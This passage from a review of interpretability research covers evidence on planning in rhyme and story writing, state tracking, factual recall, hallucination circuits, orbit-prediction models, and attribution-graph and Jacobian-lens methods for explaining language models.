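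Then they copied activations between pairs of prompts. One prompt ended its first line with "a sudden sense of fright" and the other with "a sudden sense of fear". If copying an activation from the second prompt into the first made the model write "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear", the activation had controlled the rhyme. The table shows how often this happened when they replaced the activations at every layer.

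| Model | Swap at the last word | Swap at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the newline for the rhyme. Up to about layer 30, the last word of the first line controlled the rhyme, and after that the newline did. Five attention heads moved most of the information from that word to the newline. Patching the path through those five heads produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing the whole activation at the best single layer. Every other model used the last word of the first line when producing the rhyme, although the newline contained the same information.

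Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples for each, so the exact percentages could easily shift, but the gap between 67% and 7% is too large for that to matter much. Their result establishes forward planning in Gemma-3-27B, but they measured only the rhyme and didn't examine the words leading up to it. Maar and colleagues supply some of the missing evidence. They found that steering the same model at the newline affected the rest of the line about as much as steering at the last word did.

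Size alone can't explain the pattern. Llama-3 70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B but shows almost no effect at the newline, while Gemma2 9B, the smallest of the three, responded to steering there. Something in how Google built or trained the two Gemma models probably matters, but nobody has identified it.

The most recent attempt to repeat the Claude experiment used four models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, added a feature for a new word, such as "around", at the newline before the last line of a short poem. In one setup, 703 of 720 lines began with the new word, and the rhyme stayed the same. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out". The feature had a strong effect, but only on the next token.

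Jacopin may have tested the wrong features. The Anthropic researchers had worked back from a finished line, while Jacopin searched for features that directly favour rhyming words. A second experiment with Gemma 2 2B avoided this problem by replacing the entire activation at the newline with one from a poem that needed a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin reads this as limiting where the Claude result applies, not as refuting it. That seems right, since Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably hundreds of times larger than these models, and Ma and Rui also found nothing at the newline in the smaller Gemma-3 models.

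The researchers disagree less about the facts than the titles of their papers suggest. Almost all the models carry information about the rhyme before they write the rhyming word. Claude 3.5 Haiku and at least one version of Gemma use a copy of that information stored at the line break. Most of the others seem to retrieve the rhyme from the first line when they are near the end of the second. Whether to call that planning depends on how closely the words in between relate to the rhyme.

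### Predicting the next event in a story

A couplet shows planning over about eight tokens, and the ending has to satisfy only one simple rule. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models look further ahead in fiction. It uses 500 stories from each of four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters, all written in response to the prompt "Write a long story".

They divided the stories into events because, unlike the rhyme researchers, they had no particular word to look for in advance. An event had to bring about a meaningful new situation, which excluded descriptions and minor actions. A language model, GPT-6 Sol, found 23,355 events, or about 12 per story, and labeled each as one or more of three types. An internal event changes what a character thinks, feels or wants. A social event changes a relationship or the structure of a group, and a world-state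 event changes something in the outside world. For example, William's knights getting the potion is a world-state event because they now possess something new.

Three people checked the events in 30 of the stories. At least two of them accepted 92% of the events, but also 29% of a set of minor actions that GPT-6 Sol had left out. The distinction between an event and a detail is therefore somewhat unclear, but the labels are still usable.

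The researchers recorded the model's activations at the end of each event and trained probes on them to predict the labels of the next event, the one after it, and so on. They evaluated the probes by average precision, which is high when a probe gives its highest scores to the places where, say, a social event follows. Average precision is 1 for a perfect probe and equals the share of events that have the label for a probe with no information.

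The activations beat that baseline for at least four events ahead in every model, and for nine in Gemma-4-31B. This seems striking at first, because events were on average 344 characters (roughly 60 words) apart, so nine events can cover much of a story.

But a careful reader could also guess some of what is coming. If two brothers have quarrelled over a farm, a later social event is likely, and a probe could predict one from activations that represent only the quarrel. Jung and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of predictor on the text alone, using an embedding model to turn passages into lists of numbers that represent their content. One version embedded everything written so far as a single passage, and the other averaged embeddings of its parts. They also tried a predictor that used only the number of sentences and tokens the model had written. The table gives the scores for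 the next event, averaged over the three labels.

| Model | No information | Length so far | Better of the two text predictors | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.472 | 0.541 | 0.611 | 0.701 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.430 | 0.520 | 0.602 | 0.643 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.473 | 0.590 | 0.673 | 0.754 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.466 | 0.513 | 0.575 | 0.656 |

Length alone provides between a quarter and two-fifths of the improvement in prediction that the activations provide over no information. All the stories came from one prompt, and models probably tend to put certain kinds of event early and others late. A predictor can use this pattern without any information about the plot.

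For the next event, the activations still beat both text predictors in all four models. From the second event onwards, they never beat both by a statistically reliable margin. For the third to eleventh events in Gemma, the better text predictor scored slightly higher than the activations. Most of the information the probes extracted about later events was therefore available from the story so far.

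The advantage for the next event is harder to interpret. A model computes its activations from the prompt and the text it has written, so these determine everything the activations contain. The result shows that the next kind of event is easier to read from the activations than from these particular embeddings. Jung and colleagues say that a stronger text predictor might do better. When they embedded only the last three sentences, the embeddings' score rose a little in three of the four models but stayed below the activations' score.

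Even so, we would expect this advantage if the models had begun to prepare the next event by the time the last one ended. We would also expect it if the activations only summarised the current situation very well, and the probes can't distinguish between these two explanations.

### Steering a story towards other people

The researchers then tried to change the events by steering with a direction derived from the probe for social events. They steered at one layer, at every token from the end of the prompt onward.

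They measured the steering strength in multiples of how much activations normally vary along the direction. Positive steering should produce more social events and negative steering fewer.

In OLMo, steering at the lowest strengths had no reliable effect. At a strength of 16, positive steering raised the share of social events by 17 percentage points and negative steering lowered it by 24. At 32, the share rose by 26 points and fell by 33. These are large changes, since about 38% of the model's events are normally social. At the higher strength, the average number of social events per story went from 3.7 to 4.8 with positive steering and to 0.8 with negative steering.

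Positive steering at 32 also made the stories worse. The average number of events fell from 9.1 to 6.6. Of 100 stories, 8 had disruptive repetition, 5 broke down as narratives and 7 contained no events, with some stories probably counted more than once. The share of internal events fell by 16 points and the share of world-state events by 24, although neither had to fall, since one event can have several labels. Positive steering at 16 caused no breakdowns, so the effect doesn't depend on damaged text. A random direction of the same size lowered the share of social events by 7 to 8 points, which makes the increases in that share more convincing and the decreases slightly less so.

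Steering failed in Gemma, although its activations had given the best predictions. In a pilot with 30 stories per condition, steering in either direction at a strength of 8 lowered the share of social events, and most of the stories broke down. At 16 and 32, every steered story broke down. The researchers chose OLMo for the main experiment partly because the pilot had worked there, and they reused the pilot's 30 random seeds among the 100. The result is therefore solid for OLMo, but nobody has yet shown that it holds for other models. The failure in Gemma may come from the layer or the strengths they chose. It also repeats Ma and Rui's finding with rhymes that information a probe reads easily may give a researcher no control over the text.

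### Whether any of this is a plot

The steering experiment does not show that OLMo had planned its social events. Because the researchers steered the model at every token, it could have improvised throughout, favouring arguments, meetings and reconciliations at each step. Under Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning, a change at one moment would have to affect both a later event and the text leading up to it. Jung and colleagues did not test this, and they say their results don't establish a planning mechanism.

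The labels are also too broad to describe a plot. If a probe had predicted a social event at the end of the story about the teacher, the prediction would have fitted her retirement party, a reunion with a former pupil or a fight with the headmaster. A model could carry reliable information about the kind of event to come without having settled on a particular event.

This limits what the study can show about whether a model has Benzon's five segments in place when it starts to write or just follows the usual form of such stories. In either case, the types of later events would be partly readable in advance, and text predictors could do about as well as activations. The reported tests also begin after the first event, so they don't show what was in place when the model had read only the prompt.

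There is no good evidence yet that a language model represents a plot before writing it. The best evidence for latent planning of any kind concerns a single word at the end of a line, and only some models show even that. Larger models may plan more, since Hanna and Ameisen found that planning improved with size in the Qwen-3 family. The models in all the studies of open systems are small compared with the best ones available at the end of 2026, and nobody has published a comparable test of those larger models on stories.

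A model might also keep several possible plots open, and experiments that look for one fixed ending would miss this. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes models trained to find paths through a network of points. When two routes were correct, the activations held more information about the correct route the model did not take than about an unrelated decoy. In a model trained in the usual way to predict the next token, they held 7.6 times as much on short paths and about 1.5 times as much on long ones. The models prepared many steps ahead when finding paths, but only a few when producing strings that followed a grammar.

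Researchers could measure this because they knew every correct route. For a story, they would have to guess which other endings the model might have written, perhaps by having it continue the same opening a hundred times. If the teacher retires in 40 of the continuations and takes a job at another school in 35, they could look for both outcomes in the activations at the end of the opening. They would still need to change the activations that represent retirement and see whether the letter from the pension office disappeared from the story.

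## Repair instructions and accounts of astronomy

A driver can test a model's instructions for changing a tyre by following them, and researchers can check Benzon's other example, accounts of exotic astronomical objects, against facts such as a pulsar's spin rate. One of the main obstacles to studying stories is that they lack such a test, since nobody can prove that retirement was the wrong ending for a story about a teacher. At many points in repair instructions or an account of astronomy, researchers can compare the score of a right word with that of a wrong one, as Wang and colleagues did with "Mary" and "John". They also have more to explain, because an account of the mechanism should cover why the content is correct and what goes wrong when it isn't.

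### What a repair guide needs

To explain how to change a tyre, a model has to recall the parts and tools, put the steps in a workable order and keep track of the car's state. For example, the driver should loosen the wheel nuts slightly before raising the car, because a wheel off the ground tends to turn with the wrench. If the user describes a fault instead of asking for a particular repair, the model also has to work out what is broken.

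*Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) took 991 questions from Reddit about phones, computers and lost data, and compared six models' answers with solutions by technicians who had more than ten years of experience. GPT-5.4 did best, but all six models made substantial errors in diagnosing circuit boards and in deciding what to do first. They often recommended risky recovery steps before telling the user to secure the data. Each step might be reasonable by itself, but attempting recovery first can destroy the data. Another language model graded the answers, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the study is more useful for identifying possible errors than for measuring current ability.

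The closest thing to a mechanism for diagnosis comes from medicine. The Anthropic researchers who studied the carrot couplet also described to Claude 3.5 Haiku a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant, with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and had it name one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentioned, had become active and activated features for its other symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Claude asked about decreased appetite instead, which fits a bile duct disorder it had also represented. A model might diagnose a phone in much the same way, going from its symptoms to a likely fault and then to the next check. But this was a textbook case, and in another case the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude was weighing one diagnosis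 against another.

### Shuffling five tyres

The most exact results on tracking state come from a task in which a model follows a set of objects through a series of shuffles. Mechanics similarly shuffle a car's four tyres and the spare between positions so that they wear evenly. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained small language models, mainly with 160 million parameters, to give the arrangement of three or five objects after every shuffle in a sequence of 100.

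The obvious procedure is to apply the shuffles one at a time, but Li and colleagues found no evidence that the models did this. Some models seemed to combine neighbouring shuffles first. Two shuffles make one larger shuffle, two of those cover four of the original ones, and so on:

$$h_{t,l} = h_{t-2^{l-1},\,l-1}\; h_{t,\,l-1}$$

Here $h_{t,l}$ is the combined shuffle that the model holds at position $t$ after layer $l$. It consists of the two shuffles on the right-hand side, applied from left to right. Each layer doubles the number of shuffles covered, so seven layers are enough for all 100. Li and colleagues call this the associative algorithm.

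Other models used a shortcut, first computing whether the shuffle took an odd or even number of swaps. Any shuffle can be built from swaps of two objects, and the number of swaps needed for a given arrangement is either always odd or always even. Five tyres have 120 possible arrangements, so this step ruled out 60 of them. The models then narrowed down the rest with a version of the associative algorithm.

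To tell the procedures apart, the researchers changed the first shuffle and then restored the original activations for part of the sequence, in one layer at a time. In models of the first kind, the stretch they had to restore to recover the original answer grew exponentially with depth, as the formula predicts. In models with the shortcut, restoring a medium-length stretch often gave an arrangement that was wrong specifically in whether it was odd or even. Probes could read odd or even from the early layers only in the models with the shortcut. These models also had attention heads that picked out the odd shuffles. On long sequences, they still got odd or even correct after they had begun to get the arrangement wrong.

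Probing a model and restoring its activations always indicated the same procedure. Even so, Li and colleagues warn that a model could pass all these tests and still work somewhat differently from the procedure they indicate. Sometimes the order of the training examples alone determined which procedure a model learned.

### How far this is from changing a tyre

Tracking a tyre change is easier in one respect than tracking the shuffles. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) ranks problems by how much each update depends on what came before. "Raise the car" leaves the car raised whatever happened earlier, so a model needs only the most recent step that affected its height. After a swap, though, a tyre's position depends on the whole sequence. Shuffling five objects is hard enough that theorists can convert many other tracking problems, including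 running simple programs, into it. That mathematical result doesn't show that a model would treat a repair as a series of shuffles.

The repair is harder in other respects. Shuffles can come in any order, but a wheel can't come off while the nuts still hold it. Some changes in a repair, such as a snapped bolt, can't be undone, whereas another shuffle can always reverse the last one. The shuffling task's text also gives every effect in full, while a reader of "raise the car" has to infer that the wheel no longer touches the ground. Most importantly, the models were given the shuffles, but someone writing a repair guide has to choose the steps. Li and colleagues leave open whether models use either procedure for situations described in ordinary language.

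### What happens when a model reads "remove"

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied existing language models using texts closer to ordinary language. Each short text was about seven boxes and included instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", followed by a question about the contents of one box. These texts are similar to a list of parts and where they go.

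The researchers trained probes on the last word before the answer. In CodeLlama-13B, probes for whether an object was in the box the question asked about were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Probes for which of all the boxes held each object were right less than 30% of the time. The model therefore doesn't seem to keep an up-to-date record of every box, and seems instead to gather the relevant information once the question specifies a box. A linear probe could miss information stored in a more complicated form, but the researchers also looked for earlier states of the box, layer by layer, and found no sign that the model worked through the instructions in order.

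Putting an object into a box worked much like the lookbacks in the stories about Bob and Carla, but removal worked differently. The model attached a kind of "removed" tag to the object's name, which lowered the object's rank among the possible answers. The tag did not depend on the box, so the object effectively disappeared from every box. The usual test doesn't reveal this because each object appears in only one box.

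Tang and colleagues used this to predict three situations in which the models would fail, and wrote 300 examples of each. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from a box that never held it, and the hat is in another box | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object, and the text removes one of them | 56% | 27% |
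| The text removes an object and later puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

All three predictions held for the smaller model, which is good evidence for the mechanism. Cancelling the tag at a single layer restored the missing object in 59 to 74% of failures in the first two situations. It worked less well in the third, probably because the model also has to order the steps correctly.

Repair guides often involve identical parts, such as the nuts on a wheel, and most parts that come off have to go back on. A model with CodeLlama's mechanism could lose track of four nuts after an instruction to remove one. The larger model's 1% suggests that size or training can fix the reassembly problem, though not yet the confusion between identical parts. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports much better results for natural-sounding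 narratives, so the box test may be unusually hard.

Unlike a half-written repair guide, the box task also includes a question. But each new step in the guide could serve the same purpose. To continue "Now lower the", a model has to work out what is raised, and gathering that information at that point would be enough. Researchers could test this with two half-written guides that differ only in whether the driver has already raised the car.

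This would still leave the order of the steps unexplained. *Evaluating LLMs' Reasoning Over Ordered Procedural Steps* (2025) gave models shuffled recipes to put back in order. It tests whether models can do this, but not how they do it. It also separates recipes in which every step depends on the one before from those in which some steps can be swapped, such as making the sauce before or after the meat. A model may order the steps of a tyre repair correctly because it has read thousands of similar guides, or because it represents what each step requires. An unusual repair would be a better test, because the model would have no familiar text to follow.

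### Finding a fact about a star

A repair guide also needs facts, such as which tool fits which nut, and an account of a star consists largely of facts. By 2023, work by Meng, Geva, Nanda and their colleagues had produced a fairly simple explanation of how models retrieve facts. Take the prompt "The star Betelgeuse is in the constellation of". Early attention heads gather the pieces of the name at its last token. Feed-forward layers then add what the model has learned about the star, perhaps that it is red, huge and in Orion. Finally, attention at the end of the prompt picks out the constellation. In an idealised version, a feature for the name has weights that add the associated facts whenever the feature is active. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) illustrates this version with Michael Jordan.

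Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested the middle step on 2,000 prompts for each of two 8-billion-parameter models. One prompt was "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They processed Merkel's name through only some of the layers and fed the skipped layers activations for Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers for that fact.

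The necessary processing usually finished early, on average by about layer 5 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. The model typically needed several layers, and no single one held the fact. In Qwen, 79% of the paths skipped at least one layer. For about four facts in five, the researchers also found a second set of layers that could recall the fact, usually deeper in the network. They conclude that the common picture of facts stored in particular layers is "simplistic and misleading". The second set may matter less than it seems to, because nobody knows whether the models use it when researchers don't intervene.

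Many facts in astronomy also depend on the date. The Solar System had nine planets in 2000 and has had eight since 2006, when astronomers reclassified Pluto. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) describes two routes by which four open models recall the fact that was true in a given year. In the first, the year changes the model's representation at the subject's name, so that attention retrieves the right version of the fact. In the second, information about the year moves directly from the text to the end of the prompt, where feed-forward layers turn it into a preference for one answer. Most questions use both routes, and their effects add up. Recall is therefore partly a choice between competing facts.

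### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

When a model has no fact to retrieve, it may invent one. When the Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and said it couldn't find a record of him. Without the chat format, the same model had answered "Pickleball".

In the chat, a group of "can't answer" features was active, and features for unfamiliar names strengthened it. Both groups seem to be on by default. For Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppressed both groups, and Claude said "Basketball". When the researchers activated the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, Claude named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess.

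This suggests how an invented fact can arise without anyone interfering with the model. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that Karpathy did not write. Some of the known-name features were weakly active, presumably because Claude recognised Karpathy's name, and they held back the features that would have led it to decline. When the researchers suppressed the known-name features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. In the same way, a model writing about a well-known nebula could recognise the nebula's name, lack the name of the astronomer who first measured its distance, and supply a plausible one.

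The account is incomplete. The researchers had to change the features by much more than their normal range to get clear effects, and activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan. The account also may not apply to every model. Ferrando and colleagues found a similar default in Gemma 2, but *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes the reverse in Qwen3-1.7B, which attempts an answer by default. All 147 of that model's refusals concerned events after its training data ended. The difference probably comes from the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

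Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured each model's leaning just before it began to reply:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

The first term is the score of the most likely word that begins an answer, and the second is the score of the most likely word that begins something like "I don't know". A positive $\Delta$ means the model leans towards answering. $\Delta$ was positive for 27% of the questions that had no supportable answer, although it was generally lower for these questions than for the others.

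A small set of attention heads and feed-forward layers, typically about 5% of the total, influenced the decision most. Parts in earlier layers made an answer more likely, and later parts made it less likely, though often too weakly. This looks more like Qwen's default than Claude's. Strengthening the later parts even a thousandfold barely reduced the number of unsupported answers, so finding the parts did not provide a simple way to control those answers. A small classifier trained on the parts' activations worked better, making the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the models themselves.

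These results explain invented facts better than the tests in the narrative study do, where removing story features had small and mixed effects. But they concern only whether a model starts a short answer. A page about a nebula contains dozens of claims, and a model that was right to start writing can still invent one of them.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

An account of an astronomical object should also explain why it behaves as it does. Kepler could predict where a planet would be by fitting an ellipse to its path, while Newton's law of gravity explained why the planet followed that path and also applied to other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network trained only to predict orbits would resemble Kepler's method or Newton's law.

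The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and wrote each one as a sequence of positions, for a total of about 20 billion tokens. A transformer with 109 million parameters, the same general design as a language model, learned to predict the next position. Its predictions on new solar systems were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error.

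The researchers then trained the model a little further to predict the force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system. Newton's law makes this easy:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

In Newton's law, the gravitational force between two bodies depends only on their masses and the distance between them. The orbit model predicted these forces poorly. In a larger test, Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. It found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and none of the laws made sense. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. When they gave a simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time. The test can therefore succeed, and the orbit model seems to have learned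 separate rules of thumb.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the model received its data. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with a separate token for each, so the model had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Liu and Sanborn's group used ordinary numbers instead and added some noise during training. Probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly when their model had access to 100 past positions, and the force almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.999) when it had access to only two. The first, Keplerian model made better predictions than the second, Newtonian one. However, the researchers did not test whether the Newtonian model could use the force for a new task, which Vafa's model had failed to do.

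These models were not trained on any text about gravity, unlike chatbots, whose training data includes Newton's law many thousands of times and which can write it down. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test with o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions and ten values of the force, and asked for the other 440. Most of the results were poor, but the prompt never said that the numbers were forces, so the models also had to guess what they were predicting. *Large Language Models Achieve Gold Medal Performance at the International Olympiad* (2025) reports that by October 2025 language models had reached gold-medal level on the exams of an international astronomy olympiad, though they still made some conceptual errors.

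The orbit study therefore can't show that chatbots lack Newton's law, but it does show that excellent predictions are weak evidence that a model has learned the underlying law. This applies to text as well. A chatbot might write a correct paragraph about why a comet speeds up near the Sun by using a general representation of gravity or by drawing on many remembered paragraphs about comets. To find out which, researchers would have to ask about situations that no textbook covers, or find the representation and change it.

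### What a full page would still need

Suppose someone asks a model for a page about magnetars, which are neutron stars with extremely strong magnetic fields. Researchers can explain a fair amount about how a model retrieves one fact about a named object, and something about why it answers when it should decline. In the tyre example, they can also explain how some models work out where each object is when a question requires it. They can't yet explain how a model decides to cover neutron stars before magnetic fields, or to leave out the equation for a beginner. The order of steps in a repair guide is unexplained for much the same reason: it depends on what the reader will know or have done by that point, and the experiments on recall and tracking supply that context in the prompt.

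None of these studies follows a model through a whole page and explains how it combines these abilities. But the content can be checked, so researchers could start with the mistakes. They could have a model write a few hundred pages about real stars, mark every false claim, and compare how active the features for known names were just before the false claims and just before the true ones. If the features were no more active before the false claims, the explanation that worked for Karpathy's paper would not be enough to explain the mistakes in a whole page.

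## From single tokens to whole texts

To explain a whole page, researchers would first need a way to explain each of its tokens. Their most detailed method is the attribution graph, which Anthropic's researchers used to find the "rabbit" features at the line break and the pre-eclampsia features in the medical case. Each graph covers only one token, so a page needs hundreds of them, and even together they may not explain the page.

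### How to draw an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Circuit Tracing*. They start by training a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to do the work of the model's feed-forward layers. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation, whereas a transcoder takes what goes into a layer and predicts what comes out, using a small number of active features. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the activation at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

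$$\hat{y}^{\,l} = \sum_{k=1}^{l} W^{k \to l} a^{k}$$

Here $\hat{y}^{\,l}$ is the predicted output of feed-forward layer $l$, $a^k$ lists how active the features at layer $k$ are, and $W^{k \to l}$ contains the weights from those features to that output. A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of the feed-forward layers. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

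The replacement model makes mistakes, so for each prompt the researchers build a corrected copy. At every layer and token, they add an error term equal to the difference between what the real layer produced and what the features produced. They also fix the attention patterns at the values they had in the real model. The copy now gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, and the influence of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

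$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

The activity of feature $s$ is $a_s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to feature $t$. Suppose a feature that makes the word "retired" more likely gets 1.2 from a "pension" feature, 0.3 from an "old age" feature and 0.5 from error terms. The total is 2.0, and a quarter of it is unexplained.

A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of such connections, so the researchers prune it. They keep the parts that most influence the output, counting both direct and indirect effects. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. They then group similar features by hand and test the result by suppressing features in the real model.

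In one example, Claude completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features for saying that word's first letter in the right place, and these lead to features for saying "DAG".

### What the graphs leave out

Without the error terms, the best replacement for a small 18-layer model picked the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy tokens by using only those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the figure for ordinary text could well be higher. They also measured how much of a graph's influence passes through error terms. They could trace about 61% of the influence on the output all the way back to the prompt through features. On a more lenient score that gives partial credit, the graphs accounted for 80%.

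Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, estimated that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They said the share was hard to quantify and that even their successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

These figures date from March 2025, and the tools have since spread. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes a public library for drawing the graphs, which its developers tried on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Goodfire's 73% figure for its neuron descriptions is newer, but it concerns one neuron at a time, so it can't be compared with the share of prompts that a graph explains.

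The fixed attention patterns are a bigger problem for stories than the percentages suggest, because much of the interesting computation in a story probably consists of finding the right earlier passage. Take the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Claude continues with "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally". The graph doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which researchers had already explained with induction heads, the same heads that complete "Mr Dursley". Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this gap made their graphs "essentially useless".

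### Eight hundred graphs

A 600-word story has about 800 tokens and so needs about 800 graphs. If a replacement model agrees with the original on half of all next tokens, and each agreement is independent of the others, the chance that it reproduces 20 tokens in a row is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

or about one in a million. Even at 80% agreement, it would manage 20 in a row only about once in 87 tries. It would usually be writing a different story before the end of the second sentence.

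The original model would fail a similar test against itself. Suppose it gives "retired" a probability of 60% and "resigned" 40%. Two runs would choose the same word 52% of the time (0.36 + 0.16), and they would agree at 20 such points in a row about twice in a million tries. Both runs use the same mechanism, but their stories differ because the software picks tokens partly by chance. A replacement model could therefore write a different story from the original even if it chose its words for the same reasons.

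The copy could also write the same story through different computations. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a transcoder with no error on its training texts might still compute differently from the model. They therefore changed features in both the corrected copy and the real model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The differences grew considerably over later layers. This comparison is a better guide to the graphs' errors than a count of matching words.

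Someone explaining a finished story would also start each graph from the real text, so a mistake about token 40 wouldn't affect the graph for token 41. The difficulty is connecting the graphs. The one for "retired" might lead back to "pension" in the second paragraph, and the one for "pension" might lead back to the teacher's age in the first. If each graph has a one in four chance of being informative, independent of the others, a chain of three graphs can be traced to the end in one case out of 64. Nobody knows whether the success rate for chosen prompts applies to the words of a story, so this calculation is only an illustration.

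The number of feature activations is also a difficulty. At 235 active features per token, 800 tokens involve 188,000 activations, and pruning 90% of them would still leave nearly 19,000.

### Backups, duplicates and changes of procedure

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found that it works out Texas as an intermediate step. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento". But the graph also contained a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so the model both reasoned and remembered. The teacher's retirement could likewise follow both from the letter in the second paragraph and from patterns the model learned from other stories about ageing teachers.

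Duplicates make ablation hard to interpret, and self-repair like that in the name circuit makes it harder. For example, one head might add 3 points to the score of the right word, while a backup adds nothing until the first head is removed, and then adds 2.5. Removing the first head would lower the score by half a point, removing the backup alone would change nothing, and removing both would lower it by 3. A researcher who tested parts one at a time would conclude that neither matters much. Testing pairs is manageable for the 26 heads of the name circuit, which form 325 pairs, but the 1,211 story features in Llama form 732,655. A backup may also involve more than two parts.

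A model can also repair a suppressed idea by drawing on the earlier text of the story. If a researcher suppresses the idea of retirement for one sentence, the letter from the pension office is still in the text, and the model can get the idea from it again at the next token.

A model may not use the same mechanism from one text to the next. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with the word "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. The tool may be part of the reason, since larger transcoders split concepts into more specific features. Even so, researchers have to group features by hand, and the group they find for one story may not be active in the next.

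Many automated methods for finding circuits have the opposite fault. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) criticises them for treating a component as equally relevant at every position in the text. Such methods could easily miss a head that matters only at the start of a new paragraph. The paper proposes circuits that distinguish between positions, even when the examples differ in length.

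### Reading a model's concepts with the Jacobian lens

Anthropic has also developed techniques that describe a model's workings in plain language. Researchers use them to study which concepts the model has available at a given point, rather than to trace every connection.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces one such technique, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. The researchers measure how a tiny change to the activation at one layer would alter the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They average this over a thousand passages:

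$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{l,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

The averaging removes effects that depend on a particular passage. In a question about capitals, a nudge towards "France" might mainly make "Paris" more likely, and in a question about languages it might favour "French". Averaging over many passages leaves the tendency to say "France" itself. To read a new activation, the researchers multiply it by $J_l$ and convert the result into scores for every token in the vocabulary. These scores give a ranked list of words the activation would tend to make the model say, now or later.

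For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, such swaps produced the intended answer in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

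They also tested whether different parts of the model read the same direction. Replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed the answers to questions about the country's capital, language and continent. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked 76 times, and 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

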